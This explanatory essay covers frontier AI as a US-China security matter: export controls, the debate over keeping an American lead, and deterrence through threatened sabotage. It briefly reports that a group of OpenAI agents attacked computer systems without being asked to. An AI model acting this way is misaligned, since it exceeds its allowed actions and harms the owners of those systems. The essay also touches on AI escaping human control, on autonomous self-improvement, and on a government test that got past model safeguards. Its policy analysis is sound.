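# Frontier AI as a national security matter: the United States, China and the race in AI capability

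## How frontier AI became a national security matter

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, build these models mainly as commercial products for writing, programming and office work. Over roughly a decade, the American and Chinese governments have also come to regard them as a source of state power. In June 2026, President Donald Trump assigned the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to decide which models are strong enough at cyber operations to warrant government access before release.

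Much of the American reasoning assumes that a Chinese model will, within months, match whatever a leading US model can do. People who share this assumption disagree about nearly all of its implications.

### What goes into a frontier model

The official American definition of a frontier model, from President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), is a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted tests. Because this definition is relative, a model stops qualifying once better ones appear, even though it keeps all its capabilities, including any dangerous ones.

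Building a frontier model takes compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips), data and methods. Developers use thousands of chips at once to train the model on vast quantities of text, code and images. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and after each error the training software slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Further training, on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers, enables the model to follow instructions and carry out long pieces of work. Better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, which is one reason latecomers can catch up while spending less than leaders spend to advance.

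A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a very large computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Biden's memorandum classes weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would substantially lower an outsider's cost of recreating or using a model's abilities. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A government that wants to restrict AI therefore faces different problems with chips, methods and weights. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but methods spread through research papers and the engineers who know them, and a thief can copy weights without removing the original file.

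Frontier AI also differs from earlier strategic technologies in who owns it. According to the memorandum, American security institutions pioneered radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion, but the recent shift in AI happened mostly outside government. Private companies have the expertise and much of the computing power, so a state that wants to use or restrain a frontier model has to deal with a firm that has its own customers.

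### Four ways capability bears on state power

The clearest case is cyber operations. Nearly all software contains flaws, and some let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. Finding such flaws and writing code to exploit them used to take rare expertise, but models that program well can now do both. Anthropic reported this ability in an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). A list of previously unknown flaws could help an intelligence service break into foreign networks or help the software's makers fix their products.

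In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump White House judged current AI "particularly well-suited to processing raw intelligence data". It called for data centres able to withstand attack by the most capable states. It also wanted the Defense Department to sign agreements with cloud companies giving the department priority use of their computers in a national emergency. Much of the plan's military chapter concerns more routine matters, such as listing which office and operational tasks the armed forces could automate.

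A different worry is that a model could teach more people how to make a nerve agent or a pathogen, which few now know how to do. This danger comes more from small groups than from great powers, which already employ the experts. In his memorandum, Biden assigned the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration to test models for nuclear risks and asked several departments to plan classified chemical and biological tests together. He also asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons.

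AI's effects on economic and research strength are slower and may matter most. Wealth pays for armies, and a country whose laboratories work faster will design better materials, medicines and weapons. The Action Plan therefore calls for automated laboratories in fields from chemistry to neuroscience. Models can also help build their successors, so a country that leads in AI might be able to use that lead to extend it.

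The same model serves all four purposes. A state can ban the export of a missile guidance system with little effect on civilian trade, but restricting a frontier model's hacking ability also affects programmers who use that ability to test their own code.

### What changes when an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for the passage of an issue from ordinary policy to security policy. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that securitisation begins when someone in authority declares that a thing of value, usually the state, faces an urgent threat to its survival. If the relevant audience accepts the declaration, it justifies measures that ordinary rules would forbid. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitising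 move", which may fail. For example, road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments handle road deaths through routine policy and have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

Scholars dispute what must happen before an issue counts as securitised. The 1998 book requires existential threats, emergency action and a break with the rules, while Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, cites critics who doubt that emergency measures should be the test. The theory also leaves open whether the threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) write in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that an issue is securitised once people have been persuaded of the danger, whether or not the danger exists.

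Treating AI as a national security matter changes who makes decisions about it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has been the industry's main government contact for testing, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan hearing charter* (2026). It does unclassified work inside a standards agency. Under Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA director determines which systems are "covered frontier models". Commerce helps design the wider scheme, but the order does not list it among those the director should consult on that decision.

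Technology policy and security policy also use different legal powers. Technology policy normally runs through statutes, public rule-making and the courts, while security policy draws on powers the executive already holds, such as classification and export control. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the public-comment and judicial-review rules that bind other agencies. By its own terms, the June order creates no mandatory licence for releasing a model, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

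Secrecy is also growing. Biden's memorandum has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, and Trump's order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Officials will share the results with developers "as appropriate". This is reasonable because anyone who read a test that uses real attack methods would learn them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test measures what it should.

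Treating an issue as a security matter also changes the standard of proof. In ordinary politics, a regulator weighs a measure's costs and benefits using evidence that the affected companies can contest. In the scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt from earlier work, a government that sees a *risk* adds safety margins, while one that sees a *threat* claims the right to act secretly and without restriction in the name of survival. Security officials must often act on what an adversary might do, because by the time they have proof it may be too late to respond. The *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, makes this argument using Henry Kissinger's dilemma that statesmen have the most freedom to act when they know the least. The argument is fair about timing, but it would justify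 acting early on almost any fear.

### From China's 2017 plan to the spring of 2026

American politicians described AI as a contest with China before today's frontier models existed. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) traces this framing to a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2016, where Ted Cruz warned that losing the lead to China or Russia could have grave implications for national security.

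China's government adopted similar language in July 2017. In the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and a means of protecting national security. It wanted China to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Much of the plan concerns growth, ageing and public services. The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

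The NSCAI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report on 1 March 2021. The 756-page report warned that China could soon replace the United States as the world's AI leader, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). The Washington Times (2021) quoted the report's description of China as an "AI peer" and its call for billions of dollars of public spending.

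In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The design of advanced chips is the only main input to AI in which the United States has a monopoly, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* points out, which is why the controls targeted chips. The Biden administration kept tightening them until its final days in January 2025.

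Official language still varied widely. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts by government bodies, technical experts and news outlets. In an NSCAI report, which they date to 2019, passages about militarisation made up 10.67% of everything they coded, and passages about regulation 3.34%. In Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Two of the twenty-five texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue, with no security argument. These counts measure vocabulary and are weak evidence about power, and a commission focused on defence will naturally write more about it than a White House order addressed to the whole government. Still, they suggest that as late as 2023 the presidency was treating AI mainly as a risk to manage.

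The October 2024 memorandum involved the security agencies more closely in AI. It was the first National Security Memorandum on the subject (R Street Institute, *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Biden gave the NSA 120 days to build the capacity for rapid classified testing of models' offensive cyber abilities, and warned that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain and repurpose American AI advances.

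Three months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 only four months earlier. Many in Washington took R1 as evidence that China had now matched American AI, as had been forecast. But CAISI's comparison in September 2025 found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones, according to a summary in *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

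By then Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order as a burden on industry, but his administration kept the security part of Biden's policy. The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, as CAISI and had it continue testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In July 2025 Trump opened the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by calling unchallenged technological dominance "a national security imperative". The plan promises to cut red tape for companies, but it also calls for tighter enforcement of chip controls and more government testing of frontier models.

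On 18 March 2026 the US intelligence agencies published an annual threat assessment that treats AI and quantum computing as central to national security and China as the leading competitor (Kozlowskyj, *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, 2026). In April Anthropic announced that it would not put Mythos Preview on general sale. By mid-May Mahmood had written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, that AI product releases "are now national security events" (*America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

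Less than two weeks before signing the June order, Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he was concerned that it could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The signed order lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but also the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. In the terms of the 1998 theory, an audience had accepted the securitising move, but the emergency powers were only partly in use.

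### The matching assumption as an argument

The Action Plan officially states the assumption that, because America leads in AI, the dangers in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess.

1. A leading American model has an ability that matters to state power, such as finding exploitable flaws in software.
2. A rival state will have a model with the same ability within months, through its own research, by training on the American model's outputs, or by theft.
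3. The rival will then be able to use the ability against the United States, and may choose to.
4. Preparing for this takes so long that a government which waits for proof of the rival's success will be too late.
5. The United States should therefore act now as though the rival were about to have the ability.

The first and fourth premises are both well supported for cyber operations. On the fourth, Anthropic expects that securing the world's critical software might take years, while models will advance substantially within months.

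The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and its defenders interpret that premise in different ways. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that leading AI companies replicate rivals' abilities "typically within months". But his nearest example is OpenAI, which trailed Anthropic by about six months according to the reports he cites, and one American firm catching up with another does not establish that China will. Anthropic warns that such capabilities will spread to actors who are not committed to deploying them safely, a group that includes criminals as well as states. Evidence about China is also incomplete. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says that China runs models it has not made public, so the true gap could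 be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest. This uncertainty is a reason to plan for a short gap, even though it does not show that the gap is short.

The argument needs a further step between its second premise and its third. A model that matches an American one on a test gives its owner the ability in principle. To use that ability on a large scale, a state also needs chips to run many copies, skilled operators, and targets that have not yet repaired their defences.

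Someone who accepts all five steps still has to decide what acting now means. Trump's officials have mostly concluded that the country should speed up. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* notes that they use the idea of a race to explain their push for more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, in remarks that appear in Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). The case for speeding up also depends on the premise that a lead of a few months is worth having and that haste will preserve it.

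Anthropic acted on the same expectation in two other ways. It withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, which makes sense if release would have given attackers its capabilities sooner. It also shared the model with eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with more than forty others that maintain critical software. Sharing helps only if defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers learn to find them. Trump's order reflects a similar hope. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws and asks agencies to extend AI security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

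Others conclude that governments should negotiate. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who issued joint statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, argued that technical research together with "a prudent international governance regime" could mitigate most of the risks. Their argument rested on dangers to humanity as a whole and did not depend on China matching American models. Their case is stronger if China can do so, because a state that cannot stay ahead for long gives up less by accepting limits, provided that its rival accepts them too and each can verify the other's compliance. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, starting from AI's potential to amplify a state's power.

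These policies can also conflict within a single organisation. Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview because the model's abilities would soon spread, and in the same announcement argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Both can be true if the lead means always being some months ahead. But The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* objects that Anthropic conflates the case for safety rules with the case for American primacy. The more persuasively a company argues that its models could enable catastrophe, the more reason China has to see American laboratories as part of a national security project. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so that both arm. If Beijing responded by putting more money and chips into its own models, American planning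 for China to catch up would have helped China do so.

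## The case for keeping and widening the American lead

People who want the United States to stay ahead doubt that American restraint would keep China out of the AI race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on keeping very advanced AI under human control, made their case at length in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected Beijing to mount an all-out effort once AI began to automate software engineers and earn enormous sums, because China's leaders would then see what they stood to lose by falling behind.

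### How a lead in AI becomes power

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than the best human experts. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the value of such a jump with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to weapons and sensors some twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, perhaps even enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire.

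Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), writing that a country three years behind in powerful AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Such comparisons assume that a lead in models becomes a lead in equipment. Aschenbrenner supposes that it will because AI will also solve robotics, allowing automated factories to produce drones and interceptors by the million. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard objects that somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units, and that Amodei never explains how a small advantage in models becomes military domination.

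Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner argues that robots programmed to obey would remove that check, so a dictator could rule permanently. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, makes the same point about surveillance and cites the Chinese state's use of facial recognition in Xinjiang. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence, but he thinks its record makes it unwise to rely on that. He says he does not know which values are right and does not claim that America's are, but he wants to preserve political systems in which people can correct their mistakes.

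But Amodei himself warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an army of automated drones could help any government entrench itself, and he wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. If he is right, an American lead protects freedom only as far as American law restrains whoever holds that lead, and he thinks the law has gaps.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American companies, but he saw a clear way for China to catch up. It could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, having added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. It could also steal American companies' methods or the weights of a finished model. On his account, the United States would therefore lose its lead unless it defended it.

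Anthropic adds that even a short lead decides who uses a new ability first. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to find and exploit flaws in American infrastructure while defenders had nothing comparable. Anthropic expects governments to deploy such abilities within weeks of a model's completion.

### A lead as time to be careful

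Many people who worry about losing control of AI also want an American lead, because it would give developers time to slow down and make AI safer. They expect AI to do more and more of the work of building better AI. Aschenbrenner calls the resulting burst of progress an intelligence explosion. He thinks developers might have to delay for six months in the middle of it, or move much of their compute from making models stronger to making sure people can trust them. Either step would use up part of the lead. A country two years ahead could still take it, but one only two months ahead would press on for fear of what the other side was doing.

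Anthropic also argues that when Chinese companies are close behind, American ones feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. It notes that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a test in which the US government's CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

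These figures are good evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but they don't show that a close race makes American developers careless, which is what the argument needs. Events in 2026 fit that claim poorly. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Yet Washington had just begun testing models before release, and two months later the head of a leading American company was calling for a slowdown. Alarming incidents probably explain much of this, and although pressure from China may have weakened the measures, the narrowing gap did not stop them.

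That call came from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He believes the danger could be greatly reduced if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and used it to study and correct the models' behaviour. But he says developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, a limit Bauschard calls the "China clause". Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Its proposals include a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. That is a small part of the American lead as estimated in July by Tarun Chhabra, the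 company's head of national security policy, who put it at six to nine months, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

A lead gives a country room to be cautious, but somebody still has to choose caution. The Trump administration has mostly regarded losing the lead as the greater danger. Early in 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that China would win "if we hobble ourselves with unnecessary regulations", a remark that appears in *Beyond human control* (2025). When Amodei proposed slowing down, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took Trump's side against him. People who reason this way want to keep a longer lead too, and do not consider any lead long enough to give some of it up for caution.

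Ordinary safety rules may cost too little for this dispute to matter much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares an American advantage in compute of about ten to one with concrete safety demands that would cost perhaps 1–2%. That comparison is a fair answer to Sacks on testing and disclosure, but it does not cover a six-month halt, which would use up most of the lead Chhabra described.

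More fundamentally, Bauschard points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet when he writes about China he treats the same systems as obedient tools of whichever state owns them. A defender can reply that both dangers are real because nobody knows whether the control problem will be solved in time. That is a fair reply, but it gives the United States as much reason to fear its own models as China's.

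### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner has little faith in a treaty between equals. He thinks any state that takes AI seriously enough to sign one will also see that being months behind could mean being behind permanently. Either side could gain a permanent lead by secretly starting a crash programme, and each would suspect the other of doing so. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more could not have overpowered the other.

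He therefore wants the United States to secure its lead first and negotiate afterwards. Once China knew it could not win, Washington would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which states that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power.

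Amodei's version is more gradual. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, coordinates safety rules and becomes more attractive to join over time, ideally until it includes the whole world. He had already written in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that he wanted to deny authoritarian states military dominance, but not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

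Both plans need China's consent, and that is their weak point. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib still wants the United States to use the threat of throttling trade as leverage, but to get limits that bind both countries. Aschenbrenner thinks a state about to lose might attack the winner's data centres as a last resort, and he offers his deal partly to prevent that. The United States would have to make the offer while China still believed it and before China felt cornered.

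### Building faster, denying inputs and protecting weights

Supporters of an American lead recommend at least three different policies, though they often speak as if there were only one. A person can coherently want one without the others.

One way to keep the lead is to build faster. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made this the first of its 32 recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk. The Commission defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human ability in every kind of mental work, and wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. According to Axios (2025), the Commission's annual report serves as a policy roadmap for Congress.

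The Commission's evidence was thin. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, its report described the two countries as "neck and neck", but that judgement covered important technologies in general, with each country ahead in some of them. This does not show that China had its own crash programme for AGI. A freelance journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter called the basis for the recommendation "threadbare". Like the Commission, the Trump administration has wanted to go faster, but it has relied on private companies to do so.

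A different policy is to deny China the inputs it needs. Amodei argued for this in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 led many to conclude that export controls on chips had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI systems can help build better ones. He thought DeepSeek did not change this reasoning, because its savings were in line with the normal fall in training costs and American companies would match them.

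Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools for making them were the most important factor the United States could control in the gap between American and Chinese AI. Chhabra also faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly (Chhabra 2025). In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic asked the government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres that use American chips, and punish distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

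Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. In the Council's interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire said that China was using every available avenue to stay six to eight months behind, and was becoming more dependent on American technology as it did so. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation altogether. But distillation replaces only part of training, and China still needs American computing power for the rest and to serve its models to customers. Cutting off that computing power would therefore reduce what China gains from the outputs it has already copied.

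The remaining policy is to protect weights and research secrets from theft. Aschenbrenner put this first, because he thought American companies were handing China the secrets of AGI "on a silver platter". He had less hope for chip controls than Amodei, because he thought China could already make adequate, if less efficient, chips and would have enough of them within a few years. Amodei also supports stronger security and wants the law to require it, but he calls export controls the only thing that can keep China from getting millions of chips.

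The three policies have different side effects. Building faster without good security can speed up China as well, because it gives a thief more to steal. Denying chips to China lengthens the lead without requiring American companies to hurry, which is why Amodei can ask for tighter controls and a slowdown in the same September essay. But *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Better security against theft is the least provocative of the three, since it denies China nothing it has a right to.

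Some writers want several of these at once. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for both faster development and strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025).

### Can a lead be worth having if rivals always catch up?

This view assumes both that China will always match American models within months and that the United States can stretch its lead to two years. These assumptions contradict each other, and if the first is true, a lead seems to bring little benefit.

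Anthropic treats the assumption that China will match American capability as a forecast about present policy. The company argues that China stays close because it can rent or smuggle American chips and copy American models, and that closing those routes could widen the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Chhabra claimed in July that the United States would already have been a year to 18 months ahead if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. Anthropic's position is logically consistent, because a government can prepare its defences for a short gap while it works to lengthen the gap.

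The evidence that the gap would lengthen is weaker. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's latest base model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. Eighteen months later McGuire put China six to eight months behind, and Chhabra six to nine. These are rough judgements about different models, but by these estimates, all from people who favour export controls, the lag had hardly changed. Amodei had also predicted that rising training costs would soon prevent many companies from producing good reasoning models. Supporters of controls say China has kept pace through smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. They may well be right, since all three happen, but their explanation is hard to refute because any success by a Chinese company can be taken as proof of another loophole.

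Even if nothing Washington does will change how far China lags, the lead can still be useful, because defenders get each new ability before attackers in China do. Anthropic reports that, with access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But the head start is wasted if the companies and agencies with access do not use the time.

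The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If models improve by *g* each month and China trails by *L* months, the difference between the two countries' best models is about *g* × *L*, so it doubles when progress doubles in speed. Aschenbrenner relies on this when he argues that a two-year lead will matter far more during an intelligence explosion than it does now. But the larger difference mainly helps offence and research. A hospital that needs eight months to replace a vulnerable system gets no extra time from faster progress, and more flaws are discovered while it waits.

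A lot then depends on why the lag is fixed. If Chinese developers advance mainly through their own research, the United States loses a month of lead for every month it delays. Amodei's limit fits this case. If they advance mainly by copying released American models, they will slow down when American releases do. *America First* raises this possibility and suggests that American companies could then slow the frontier together without losing their lead. It calls the idea speculative and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. A high figure would weaken the argument that Chinese copying is a reason to build faster, since faster American releases would give China more to copy.

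### Commercial interests on each side

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Restrictions on distillation protect its investment in training, and fewer chips for Chinese companies would weaken its competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point in September, when Stan reported her reminder that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was ahead of its American rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. But Anthropic has also given up some sales for its position. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority owners in China as customers, wherever in the world they operate.

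Companies on the other side have equally plain interests. Nvidia earns money by selling chips, and Semafor noted in 2025 that Anthropic's support for stricter controls set it apart from Nvidia and Microsoft. In July 2026 those two companies joined Meta, OpenAI, Google and twenty others in an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that restrictions would hand the field to China. The fear of losing to China can thus serve companies that oppose trade restrictions as well as those that want them.

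Defence suppliers have benefited from the same fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race, and lists contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI. Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake, because he founded an AI-focused investment fund after leaving OpenAI. Aalborg University describes the fund as managing more than $1.5 billion.

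None of this makes the arguments wrong, and most of them can be checked without trusting the person who makes them. An exception is Chhabra's claim that the lead would have been twice as long without distillation. The evidence for how much Chinese companies copy is largely in the account records of the American companies they copy from, and those companies have not let outsiders examine those records to test the claim.

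## The cases against racing: deterrence and agreed limits

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want democracies to stay ahead of China and are willing to give up part of that lead to proceed more cautiously. Other writers agree with much of what the two say about the power of superintelligence but conclude that no country should race to build it. Some of them expect states to deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone. Others want states to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them.

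### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had led the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. Their term "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating strike in return.

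They argue that if a project to build superintelligence succeeds and its owners keep control, those owners can dominate everyone else. If the owners lose control, the AI may harm people in every country. A rival therefore has a motive to stop the project, whichever outcome is likelier. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three men ask American readers to imagine Beijing overtaking the American laboratories and coming close to AI that improves itself. They think the United States might reasonably threaten sabotage in that case, and that other powers would do the same if the positions were reversed.

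Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy, because frontier training depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not any government has adopted it as policy. They also say they are not calling for attacks.

A threatened state could respond in rising steps. It would start by spying on the project, then try covert sabotage, for example by having an insider or a hacker spoil a training run. After that it could launch open cyberattacks. As a last resort, it could physically attack the computers or, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds, the energy infrastructure that supplies them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.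 They also recommend putting data centres far from cities.

The threat can last only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Each country remained open to retaliation and so had a reason not to strike first.

The proposal would let states go on building and using most AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to become more competitive in AI and to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. They want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems would do AI research entirely by themselves, each generation building a better one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from today's practice of researchers using AI as a helper. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states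 might eventually go through recursion slowly and under joint supervision.

*Superintelligence Strategy* favours deterrence over a crash programme like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended four months earlier. It argues that China would see such a programme being built and would have strong reason to sabotage it. The paper also rejects a worldwide moratorium, arguing that there is no adequate way to verify or enforce one.

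### Seeing the project, stopping it and knowing when

Deterrence of this kind works only if a state can see what its rival is doing, can stop it, and knows when to act. Critics have found problems with all three conditions.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the three men acknowledge. Satellite images can show the size of a data centre, but not whether its computers are training an office assistant or automating AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how a government might wrongly believe that its rival was training its most advanced system at a particular site, perhaps because the rival had started to hide its work, and might consider firing missiles at it. Missing a hidden project would be just as serious, because a state cannot deter work it does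 not know about.

Stopping a project may also be harder than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that few cyberattacks have had much effect, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. A state-backed AI project would have better security than today's companies, and could use large numbers of AI agents to repair its own software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, the only option left would be a physical attack with missiles, which Hendrycks and colleagues intend as a last resort.

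Destroying a data centre also doesn't erase what people have learned. Better methods and chips keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and developers are learning to spread training over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI development for a while but not to halt it permanently.

When to act is probably the hardest question. According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the scheme assumes that AI progress will reach a level outsiders can detect in time to interrupt the work and prevent smarter-than-human AI. Fully autonomous research is a poor candidate for that level, because companies hand work over to AI gradually and there may be no single event for a rival to notice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the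 early stages of self-improvement are arguably here already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

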